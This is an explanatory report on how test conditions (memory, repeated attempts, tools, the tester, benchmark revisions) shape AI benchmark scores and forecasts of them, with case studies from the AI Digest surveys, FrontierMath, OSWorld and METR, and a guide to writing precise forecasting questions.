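In Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o found early that a short Python program could try every combination, saved the program and used it on nearly every later puzzle. Claude could have done the same but kept doing the arithmetic by hand.

The AIME, an American school mathematics contest, is a better guide to how much notes help on varied problems. Claude's score rose by 34 points, but 23 of those came from the new instructions alone, while the notes were still empty. Memory accounts for the other ten or so. Comparing the final score only with the ordinary prompt's would have made memory look about three times as useful.

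Notes can also do harm, because a wrong method in the file can lead to a whole series of wrong answers. In the simpler version of the system, GPT-4o's score on the engineering questions fell from 53% to 44%. Smaller models gained less, partly because they solved too few problems to have many useful notes to save.

In contest programming, the gain would probably be closer to the AIME result than to Game of 24. Testers at Codeforces check that problems are original, so one program is unlikely to solve forty of them. But Zheng and colleagues describe a class of problems that are much easier for a contestant who already has long pieces of code written, and a model could collect such code as it works through the problems.

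### Measuring what a model has learned

A rising score over a series of problems may only mean that the later ones were easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice on the same problems, once with its memory and once from a fresh start each time. The difference between the two is the gain. To compare different tasks, they divide it by the improvement that was still possible:

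normalized gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40% without memory and 55% with it has gained 15 of the 60 percentage points it could have gained, or 25%.

Asawa and colleagues designed their tasks so that there is something to learn during the test. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. They argue that a series of ordinary benchmark problems can't test this kind of learning, because the problems are meant to be independent and a strong enough model can do well without learning anything along the way.

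The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in view, gained 25.4%, while the same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. With GPT-5.4, however, the full history did no better than the memory system Mem0. A year earlier, Suzgun's team had found that edited notes worked better than the full history, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring 50% on the 2024 AIME with notes and 26.7% with its full history. Newer models may cope better with long histories, though the tasks were also different.

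### Feedback over long runs

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, gives agents at least 12 hours per task. The 134 tasks include large programming projects, scientific data analysis and formal proofs. An agent can test its own work any number of times. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The benchmark records the best result so far.

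This design mixes learning with luck, because an agent that submits 200 times has many chances of a good result. To separate the two, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks for 12 hours each, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, compared with 36.1 for the best of the six shorter runs. The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that continuity helps, but some of it may have little to do with learning, because an agent that restarts every two hours also loses its half-finished work.

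Scores depend heavily on the time allowed. Across all 134 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had 39.0 points after two hours and 51.3 after 12. GPT-5.4, a weaker model on this benchmark, had 39.3 after 12 hours, so it would come out slightly ahead of Opus if the two had different time limits. The average score follows a regular curve,

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the highest score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the curve is. For each of five models, a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point. A forecaster could use such a curve to convert an average score from one time limit to another. It wouldn't work for a single task, where progress comes in jumps, and probably not for 15 Hard problems.

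The effect of feedback also seems to be growing. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts were about equally good, an agent's gain over two hours rose roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If that continues, a forecast for 2030 that doesn't say whether agents may learn from the judge will leave out a larger effect than a similar forecast would have for 2025.

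The effect is smaller in professional office work. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), each of 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent has to pass one to reach the next. Agents keep their notes from task to task. Allowing one revision after a failure, with a diagnosis of what went wrong, raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points across 17 combinations of model and scaffold. The design doesn't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the second try. Requiring agents to pass the levels in order also magnifies small improvements. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each level it reaches completes 39% of all levels on average, while one with an 80% chance completes 54%.

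### The order of the problems

When a model keeps notes, its score can depend on the order of the problems. In Game of 24 the order hardly matters, because all the puzzles are alike. In a mixed set, a problem that yields a useful method helps more if it comes early. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that putting related or simpler problems early could improve results, but they didn't measure this.

The clearest measurement of the effect of task order comes from a distant field, predicting how vehicles will move. *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* (2026) describes 288 training runs, which tested four learning methods on all 24 possible orders of four road layouts, three times each. The order accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation in two standard measures of learning. Nearly all of this came from which layout was first, because the smallest one had too little data for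 an untrained model to learn from. The order of the remaining three layouts mattered about as much as the randomness of training.

These systems were changing their internal parameters, while a language model with notes changes only a text file, so the percentages don't apply to it. A bad start could still affect notes in a similar way. Asawa and colleagues handle this problem by averaging five runs, which may use different orders. *Continual Learning Exam* instead gives every system the same fixed order, which is fair but can't show whether another order would have changed the ranking.

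### When scores with memory are comparable

A test should allow memory if it is meant to measure how well a system improves on the job, which matters to a company that plans to leave an agent in one codebase for months. In such a test, the system's notes should start empty, and the same system should also take the test without notes so that readers can see what difference the memory made.

A score earned with notes isn't comparable with leaderboard scores for problems solved in isolation. If a new system scores 40% with notes and an older model scored 33% without them, the new model may be no better at solving a single problem. The score is also less certain than one from the same number of isolated problems, because one lucky discovery early in the test can help the model solve many later problems.

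Notes that carry over between runs on the same problems are a bigger difficulty. They make the second run a repeated attempt, and if they include the judge's verdicts, the model can copy every program that passed. Averaging eight such runs would no longer make pass@1 more precise, because each run would start with an advantage over the one before.

An agent could also work through all the quarterly sets from 2025, receiving verdicts on its submissions, and use its notes on a new set in 2026. On the new problems, this would be much like a person practising on past contests. But under a best-ever rule the old sets still count, so the agent could return to the problems it had practised on and set the record there.

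## How test conditions affected other forecasts of AI progress

The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast is a single question, and its published description leaves out most of the test conditions. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, is a better test of how much conditions matter, because the same group of people answered five benchmark questions with written rules, and all five now have results. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Respondents expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

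Epoch AI, which worked with AI Digest on the analysis, compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
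| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two benchmarks each have two starting scores because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and the organisers updated the figures. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution, so scores aren't percentages and can exceed 1.

### Repeated attempts

The survey allowed almost any AI system, with any tools and scaffold, under two main restrictions. The system could not have a systematic advantage over the people whose scores it was compared with, and its computing costs could not exceed the wages of a person doing the same work equally well.

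These restrictions led to different rules for different benchmarks. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, a copy of the survey question, allowed a system to make many attempts on RE-Bench and keep the best, because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked. The starting score of 0.61 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made 128 30-minute attempts at each task, at an estimated cost of $1,300. The FrontierMath question, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, does not allow a system to keep the best of many attempts, because a mathematician normally has to give a single answer.

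The ban greatly affected how accurate the FrontierMath forecast looks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that by October 2025 the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, while all runs of all models combined had solved 57%. If the combined total had counted, the median forecast of 40% would have been at least 17 points too low instead of almost exact.

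The ban on taking the best of several attempts seems to have made the starting score for SWE-bench Verified misleading. Binksmith and colleagues explain that o3's 71.7% did not count because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts. The best eligible score at the end of 2024 was 62%. Going from 71.7% to the median forecast of 88% would multiply the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks by 2.9. The same improvement from 62% gives 82.5%, close to the actual result of 80.9%. The starting score probably doesn't fully explain why the median forecast was too high, since some respondents started from the older figure of 55%, which would have lowered their forecasts.

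There may also have been little room for higher scores. In Epoch AI's tests, all models together had solved 87% of the tasks, so the median respondent expected a single model to do slightly better. Epoch AI doubts that faulty tasks held scores down to about 80%, because it puts the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI's audit, published shortly afterwards, found serious faults in at least 16% of the tasks.

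### Missing tasks and an old record

The RE-Bench question covered seven tasks, but the result of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of them. If the model had averaged 0.6 on the other two, its score for all seven would have been 0.98. If it had averaged 1.5, the score would have been 1.24. The median forecast of 1.1 lies between these figures, so it was reasonable, but nobody can tell whether it would have been as close to a seven-task score as it was to 1.13.

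The highest possible score depends on which tasks count. The survey gave an estimated maximum for each task, and these average 1.82 over all seven. With only five tasks, the average ranges from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are dropped. The result also depends on which models were tested. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro, in which case the median forecast was too low.

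Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The survey counted only unguided runs, in which a model has to complete the whole task without a list of intermediate steps. The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the survey, notes that this result was also incomplete, because Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of those, or 82%. The missing task would have lowered the score to 80% if the model had failed it, a small difference given that the median forecast was 20 points too low.

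A mistake in the starting score could matter much more. Respondents read that the record was 35%. The organisers did not know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Someone who forecast 62%, a rise of 27 points, would have forecast 72% if they had expected the same rise from 45%. That would remove half of the error, provided that the institute's test met the survey's rules.

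Epoch AI attributes the Cybench miss to other causes. It read respondents' few dozen written explanations and found that some had judged the benchmark hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, which might attract scrutiny. A forecaster with this view could have misjudged only what companies would publish, not what models could do.

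### Changes to OSWorld

OSWorld tests whether an AI agent can use a computer for tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. Its tasks changed during the forecast year. According to an Epoch AI review, an update in July 2025 affected most of the task instructions, and about 10% have changed since then. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live web data, so they can change without anyone editing them.

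XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the July update, which dealt with more than 300 pieces of feedback. Repairs like these probably raise scores, since an agent can now pass tasks that were previously impossible. Measuring the increase would require running the same agents on both versions. The students behind the human score of 72.4% worked on the original tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the best AI system, at 72.6%, has overtaken people.

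The *OSWorld* website also lets testers leave out the eight of the benchmark's 369 tasks that involve Google Drive. A score of 72.6% fits 262 successes on the remaining 361 tasks. If the agent had failed the other eight, it would have scored 71.0% on the full benchmark, slightly below the human score.

Epoch AI first reported the best score for 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points.

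By 2026, the name OSWorld could refer to several tests. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had a top score of 90.2% in August on the revised tasks. The leaderboard lists each agent's step limit, the number of runs, and whether the agent made several attempts at a task. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a separate successor with 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The successor's leaderboard has one score for tasks completed in full and another that gives partial credit.

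### Three sources of error in the FrontierMath forecast

A forecast of a benchmark score can be wrong because AI systems improved faster or slower than expected, or because the measurement changed, for example through new problems or a different tester. Or the forecaster may have predicted a different quantity, such as the best score any company reports when the question was about the best score in one organisation's tests. Two organisations tested o3 on FrontierMath, so we can use their results to estimate the size of these errors.

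The survey organisers estimated the starting score of 24% by adjusting OpenAI's reported score for o3, about 25%, for their rule on costs. The final result of 40.7%, however, came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's best score was 18.7%. Epoch AI's first published figure for o3 was about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests several reasons why OpenAI's score for o3 differed from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more computation. It may also have used a different selection of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. OpenAI's score was also for a version of o3 that it had not yet released.

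The error in the median forecast can be divided into an error in the starting score and an error in the expected rise:

forecast − result = (starting score given − starting score in Epoch AI's tests) + (expected rise − actual rise)

40 − 40.7 = (24 − 18.7) + (16 − 22) = 5.3 − 6.0 = −0.7

The median forecast was almost exactly right because two errors of five or six points cancelled out. Respondents started from a score that was too high for Epoch AI's test conditions, and they underestimated how much models would improve. If the survey had given the starting score as 18.7%, the same expected rise of 16 points would have produced a forecast of about 35%.

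Some of the actual 22-point rise may also have come from a change in the test. On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI increased its token budget, the amount of text a model can process while working on a problem, tenfold because models were increasingly running out. It then retested some recent strong models. If o3's 18.7% dates from before the change, the rise includes any gain from the larger budget.

Technical failures add a little more uncertainty. In Gemini 3 Pro's run, ten of the 290 problems ended in connection errors after repeated tries, and Epoch AI counted them as wrong. The model scored 38%, but it would have scored about 41%, slightly above the year's final result, if it had solved all ten. With 290 problems, a score near 40% also has a standard error of almost three points, so luck must have played some part in the median forecast coming within one point of the result.

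It's much harder to estimate how many respondents had another quantity in mind. Traders on Manifold argued about whether to count OpenAI's own score of 32% for its o3-mini model, although Epoch AI had measured less than half that. One trader thought it should count because the rules allowed any scaffold. Another thought scores from such different conditions were not comparable. Manifold had already settled an earlier version of the question using the 32% score. Two forecasters with the same beliefs about AI could therefore have given quite different answers, depending on whose tests they expected to count.

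The name FrontierMath also became ambiguous in the summer of 2025, when Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier to the original three. Cotra treats the survey question as covering only the original tiers. Including the fourth tier affects the score less than who runs the test does. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on the new tier's 48 private problems, so including them would have lowered its overall score from 38% to about 35%.

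The overall median also combines two very different groups of forecasts. According to Epoch AI, the median before o3's announcement was around 30 points below the eventual result, and the median afterwards around 10 points above it. That implies medians of about 11% and 51%. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland counts 138 of the survey's 413 ranked forecasters before the announcement and 275 after. If the announcement had come a week earlier or later, the mix would have been different, and the overall median probably wouldn't have been so close to the result.

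### How much of the error conditions explain

Despite these changes, most of the benchmark forecasts were fairly good. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. They gave 684 valid intervals across the five benchmarks, and about 81% contained the result. The share was lowest for Cybench, at 70%, and highest for SWE-bench Verified, at 87%. With only five results, this accuracy could be partly luck. Still, if changes in conditions regularly moved scores a lot, more of the intervals should have missed the result.

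The respondents' intervals missed the result most often on a question unrelated to benchmarks, which asked for the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion, which only 58% of the intervals contained.

Epoch AI checked whether respondents had mistakenly forecast full-year revenue instead of annualized revenue. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to full-year revenue, while 22 were vague. Cotra misread the question, but she doubts that this changed her answer, because she thinks she just multiplied the starting figure by the growth she expected.

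That starting figure, $4.7 billion, was too low because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implies that revenue would grow by a factor of 3.4, to about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure can therefore explain about 40% of the error, but even after the correction, revenue grew faster than respondents expected.

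Test conditions are also unlikely to explain all of the underestimates that the Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. Unlike LiveCodeBench Pro, these benchmarks don't get new questions every quarter, so an unusually easy new set can't have produced the record scores. Contamination could have raised later scores, and so could letting a model answer several times and submit its most common answer. But on SWE-bench Verified, contamination seems to have added only roughly 5 to 15 points. An effect of that size could explain a forecast that was 10 points too low, but not one that was 40 points too low.

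### The 2026 survey

AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, has more detailed rules. One question is about the highest score on FrontierMath's fourth tier by the end of the year. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* reproduces the conditions. If Epoch AI releases an updated version of comparable difficulty, that version replaces the old one. The organisers may include a model released in 2026 even if it was tested later. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers, has the final say.

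The rules also specify how to compare an AI system's costs with a person's. Suppose four problems would cost $100, $200, $400 and $1,000 in human wages, and a system solves half of them. The organisers add up the cheapest half, which comes to $300. For each unsolved problem, they then add the highest cost in that half, $200, for a total of $700. The system's score counts if its computing costs were no higher than that.

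The rule about updated versions soon mattered. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in those tiers and removed five. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 12 of the 50 problems in that tier and removed seven.

These repairs make old and new scores hard to compare. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old version of the fourth tier, as reported in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. That is 18 of the 48 private problems, but only about 30 of the 48 had no errors. If all 18 solved problems were among those 30, the model was already solving around 60% of the sound problems.

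Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The repairs could therefore account for about 20 points of the 50-point gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, and the rest would be a real difference between the models.

The organisers have to decide whether the new version of the benchmark, which has far fewer errors, is still of comparable difficulty. If they decide it is, the survey question will resolve to at least 88%. On the old version, a score of 88% would probably have required a model to reproduce wrong answers from the answer key. Some time after GPT-5.4's release, traders on Manifold gave only a 16% chance to a score of 80% or more.

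The survey also covers the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. According to Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the organisers will use the latest official scores if Epoch AI changes the method or the benchmarks. They may adjust the scores to keep them comparable, or declare the question ambiguous if the meaning has changed. These rules protect forecasters from an arbitrary jump in the index, but leave much to the organisers' judgment.

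### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes for each task. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, based on around eight runs per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. If t is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

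probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because a model succeeds half the time on tasks of that length. The 80% time horizon is shorter, h × (1/4)^(1/b). For a model with h = 12 hours and b = 1, it would be three hours. A forecast of "METR's time horizon" therefore needs to specify the success rate.

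In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and three among the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the institute, METR added a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. Unlike GPT-5.2's 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, this result didn't depend on which quarter's problems counted.

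AI Digest's 2026 survey asked for the doubling time of the 50% horizon instead. According to Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, the organisers will fit a line to the logarithm of the horizons of record-setting models from the previous 12 months. Using several models makes the answer less dependent on one lucky result. But the answer can change when METR revises old measurements, and one trader noted that an update had raised the figures for late 2025.

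A higher starting point makes growth look slower. If the record rises from five to 20 hours in a year, it doubles twice, so the doubling time is six months. If METR then corrects the first figure to six hours, the doubling time becomes almost seven months, even though the models haven't changed.

METR's tasks may also be too short for the latest models. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year, and noted that METR would need new tasks to measure it accurately. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March this forecast already seemed clearly too low. The AI Digest question allows METR to replace its tasks if the new ones are about as difficult as old ones of the same length, but there are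 few old tasks longer than 16 hours to compare them with.

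## How to write the conditions into a forecasting question

The question "What will be the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2026?" leaves open most of the conditions that determine a score, even though it names a benchmark, a difficulty tier and a deadline. Two forecasters with identical beliefs about AI could reasonably give answers more than 40 points apart. A writer can specify most of the missing conditions in about a page.

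### What a question must fix

The writer of a question about a benchmark score should settle nine points:

1. Problem set and version. Dates, a tier and a number of problems identify a set better than a name like "LiveCodeBench v6", which different teams use for different problems. If the owners edit the benchmark, the question also needs a version. Binksmith and colleagues told forecasters that their Cybench question would stay with the 40 tasks from the original paper of August 2024, even if the benchmark's owners changed the tasks later.
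2. Earlier problem sets. Forecasters need to know whether scores on older sets count, and whether results from before the question opened do. Otherwise they can't tell whether the present record is a minimum.
3. The rule that picks the score. The best-ever, latest-set and fixed-set rules can give three different answers from the same results. The writer should also state whether anyone may pool several sets, since GPT-5.2's 33% on one quarter's Hard problems becomes 20% over three quarters.
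4. Eligible models. An unreleased model may or may not count, and neither may a system of many agents. If a model's training cut-off has to come before the contests, the question needs a substitute for models whose developers publish no cut-off, such as the release date of the exact version.
5. Attempts and feedback. A limit of one answer per problem still allows a system to write thousands of programs and submit one. AI Digest's 2025 survey banned pass@k on FrontierMath, but an organiser told traders on Manifold that a majority vote over many answers would probably be acceptable if the computing cost no more than a person's work. Some testers go the other way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes a test on which a model must get a task right in all five attempts. A model with an 80% chance on each independent attempt would pass such a task 33% of the time,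 and would almost always pass it under pass@5.
6. Tools, web access and memory. Web search does little harm on some benchmarks and ruins others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes manual tests in which models could search the web, which Epoch AI considered valid because the problems are not public. LiveCodeBench Pro's older problems have public solutions that a model could look up. The writer should also state whether a model may keep notes from one problem to the next.
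7. The tester. On 6 November 2025, with trading open, the creator of a Manifold question about the leading AI system was still unsure whether to use Epoch AI's test or the highest score anyone had reported. Even a single tester's methods vary. GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in Epoch AI's usual software, so Epoch AI ran it by hand on the ChatGPT website, which raised the record on FrontierMath's fourth tier from 19% to 31%. A question limited to the usual software would have stayed at 19% for the time being.
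8. The number of runs. Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* uses the median of a system's last five Codeforces contests, so one lucky contest can't decide the answer. However, it offers the rating on Codeforces' own website as an alternative, with no rule for choosing between the two. Technical failures need a rule as well. Artificial Analysis withholds a result if persistent connection failures have affected it, whereas Epoch AI has counted such failures as wrong answers.
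9. Changes and closure. The organisers may correct problems, replace the benchmark, stop testing new models or never publish the relevant score. The question needs an answer for each case.

If forecasters choose among ranges, the question writer also has to say which range includes each boundary score. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* puts a score of exactly 60% in the higher of two ranges. On a test with 15 problems, scores often fall on a boundary, because solving six problems gives exactly 40% and solving nine gives exactly 60%.

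### One vague question and three precise ones

At the start of 2026, the vague question about LiveCodeBench Pro could have had any of the three openings below, each followed by the same conditions.

Best-ever version:

> What is the highest score any eligible model will have achieved on the Hard problems of a single quarterly LiveCodeBench Pro set by 31 December 2026? All sets from the first quarter of 2025 onwards count, and so do results from before this question opened. Scores that combine several quarters do not count. There is no condition on training cut-offs. The record at opening is 33%, so the answer cannot be lower.

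Latest-set version:

> On 31 December 2026, what will be the highest score of any eligible model on the Hard problems of the newest quarterly set of LiveCodeBench Pro? The newest set is the most recent one with public Hard results for at least five models. To be eligible, a model must have a training cut-off before the set's first contest. If the developer has not published a cut-off, the release date of the exact version counts instead.

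Fixed-set version:

> What is the highest score any eligible model will have achieved by 31 December 2026 on the Hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro's set for the first quarter of 2025? No other set counts. The problems and hidden tests are those in the public collection on the day this question opens. Eligibility does not depend on a model's training cut-off, so a model may have trained on the solutions.

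Common conditions:

> Any single model that the public can use by the deadline counts, at any reasoning setting, but systems that combine several models or agents do not. The model submits one program per problem without seeing any verdicts, and it has no code execution, web access or notes from other problems. If a tester has run the same model and setting several times, the average of all complete runs counts. Scores come from the official LiveCodeBench Pro leaderboard at 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026. If it shows no Hard results for the relevant set, results from other testers count, provided that those testers are independent of the model's developer and have published their settings and the verdict on each problem. If the leaderboard's organisers correct a score before the deadline, the corrected score counts. "Hard" means a Codeforces rating above 3000, even if the organisers redefine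 the tier. If there is no eligible result, the question is annulled. A named person who does not take part in the forecast settles any remaining dispute and publishes the reasons.

The fixed-set version uses the first quarter's set because outsiders can rerun it, which they can't do with the third quarter's.

This table shows the top of an invented leaderboard on 31 December 2026, when the newest set is from the third quarter of that year.

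| Model (invented) | Problem set | Hard problems solved | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Third quarter of 2025 | 5 of 15 | 33% | One attempt, no tools |
| B | First quarter of 2025 | 8 of 17 | 47% | One attempt, no tools |
| B | First quarter of 2026 | 9 of 15 | 60% | One attempt, no tools |
| B | Third quarter of 2026 | 4 of 16 | 25% | One attempt, no tools, cut-off in March 2026 |
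| C | Third quarter of 2026 | 6 of 16 | 38% | One attempt, no tools, cut-off in August 2026 |
| B | Third quarter of 2026 | 10 of 16 | 63% | Ten attempts and a terminal |
| C | First quarter of 2025 | 12 of 17 | 71% | One attempt with web search |

The best-ever version resolves to 60%, which model B scored on the problems from early 2026. The latest-set version resolves to 25%. It excludes model C's higher score because C's training data run into August and the set's first contests were in July. The fixed-set version resolves to 47% rather than C's 71%, because C used web search.

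| Version | Answer | Answer if the judge ignored cut-offs, attempts and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Best-ever | 60% | 71% |
| Latest-set | 25% | 63% |
| Fixed-set | 47% | 71% |

A forecaster who answered 40% to the vague question would be 20 points too low, 15 points too high or seven points too low, depending on the version. The conditions of the run matter about as much as the choice of rule. Changing the conditions under the latest-set rule moves the answer by 38 points, while the three strict answers differ by at most 35.

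### Questions on forecasting sites

Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* has unusually complete criteria for a question about a coding benchmark. A run must reach a pass@1 of 95% on "all problems in the active evaluation window (currently 454 tasks)" of LiveCodeBench. The benchmark's maintainers or a widely cited paper with evaluation logs must confirm it. No human may alter the code after the test starts, but an agent may use unlimited computing, retrieval and tools if it does so automatically. If nobody has confirmed such a run by 1 January 2033, the question resolves as "Not Applicable".

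Even these criteria have gaps. According to the question's introduction, an agent at 95% "never needs retries, tool chains, or human edits", but the criteria allow tools. They also allow retrieval, which could include looking up published solutions. A trader who correctly predicts that no model will reach 95% by 2033 gets no credit, because the question then has no answer.

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* covers more of the nine points. Its criteria explicitly rule out pass@k and allow the judge to adjust or disqualify a score if contamination has raised it substantially. If someone tests a 2026 model after the end of the year, the scaffold should have been available in 2026. Web access counts as an unfair advantage if the human comparison group didn't have it. Epoch AI has allowed web search in some of its own manual tests, so the judge would probably need to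 rule on a record score from such a test.

Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* resolves to yes if any AI lab "announces and verifies" a rating above 3985, the best human rating at the end of 2024. The best AI rating at that time was 2727. Under these criteria, the lab can choose the contests, the number of attempts and the method of calculating the rating, and it could also verify the result itself.

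Manifold's question *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* gave no resolution criteria, only a copy of the benchmark's launch announcement. When OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini with a Python tool, a trader asked for the question to be resolved to yes. Another trader had noticed that OpenAI's figures for an older model were well above those in the original FrontierMath paper, and asked, "Are these evaluations being done consistently?" After an appeal to Manifold's moderators, the question resolved to yes on 20 February 2025.

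*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* gives o3-mini's score in Epoch AI's own test as 11%. Epoch AI's best single run was still below 30% in October 2025, so under a rule that named Epoch AI as the tester, the question would have resolved yes at least seven months later, though still before the end of the year. The missing criteria therefore didn't change the answer to a question with a December deadline, but they would have made a large difference to a question about which month a model would pass 30%.

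Traders argued over the same score on Manifold's copy of the AI Digest question, even though its criteria were detailed. The criteria named AI Digest as the source, but traders didn't know whether it would accept a developer's own figure. AI Digest settled the dispute at the end of the year by using Epoch AI's results.

A short clause about conflicting scores would have prevented most of this. The creator of Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* announced in advance that OpenAI's score would count if OpenAI and Epoch AI both published one. The choice of OpenAI is debatable, but traders knew what to expect. OpenAI then released o3 without a FrontierMath score, although Epoch AI did publish one, and the creator waited two weeks in case OpenAI published its own.

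A named judge can decide cases the criteria don't cover, but may have an interest in the result. Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the 2025 survey, dealt with this by staying anonymous on its leaderboard. A judge who doesn't forecast at all would be a better solution.

### When a benchmark changes or disappears

Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* asked about four benchmarks, with a deadline of September 2026, and drew 143 forecasters. Three parts resolved normally, but Metaculus annulled the fourth, on FrontierMath's fourth tier. A likely cause is that Epoch AI replaced the benchmark in June with a corrected version. Manifold's question on the same tier remains valid because it has a clause about updated versions, but the clause leaves a decision to the judge.

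In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. They built an AI system that writes forecasting questions, and had an expert check 100 of them. The expert annulled three, all because the data didn't exist. A US government shutdown had halted one source, and in the other two cases the permitted sources never published the figures. A second source might have prevented some of these annulments.

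A question can also fail because an organisation redefines what it measures. AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of several risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare two of the questions ambiguous, the one about weapons and one about persuasion. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the weapons question as a yes and only the persuasion question as unresolved. The organisers apparently decided that the new weapons category was close enough to the old one. The median forecast had been 30%, so this decision gave most respondents a miss on a question that would otherwise not have been scored.

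Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* has two fallback clauses. If Epoch AI modified the benchmark significantly, the most comparable version would count. If nobody reported a new score, the question would resolve to the old record of 25.2%. The second clause guarantees an answer, but that answer would be the same whether models made no progress or nobody tested them.

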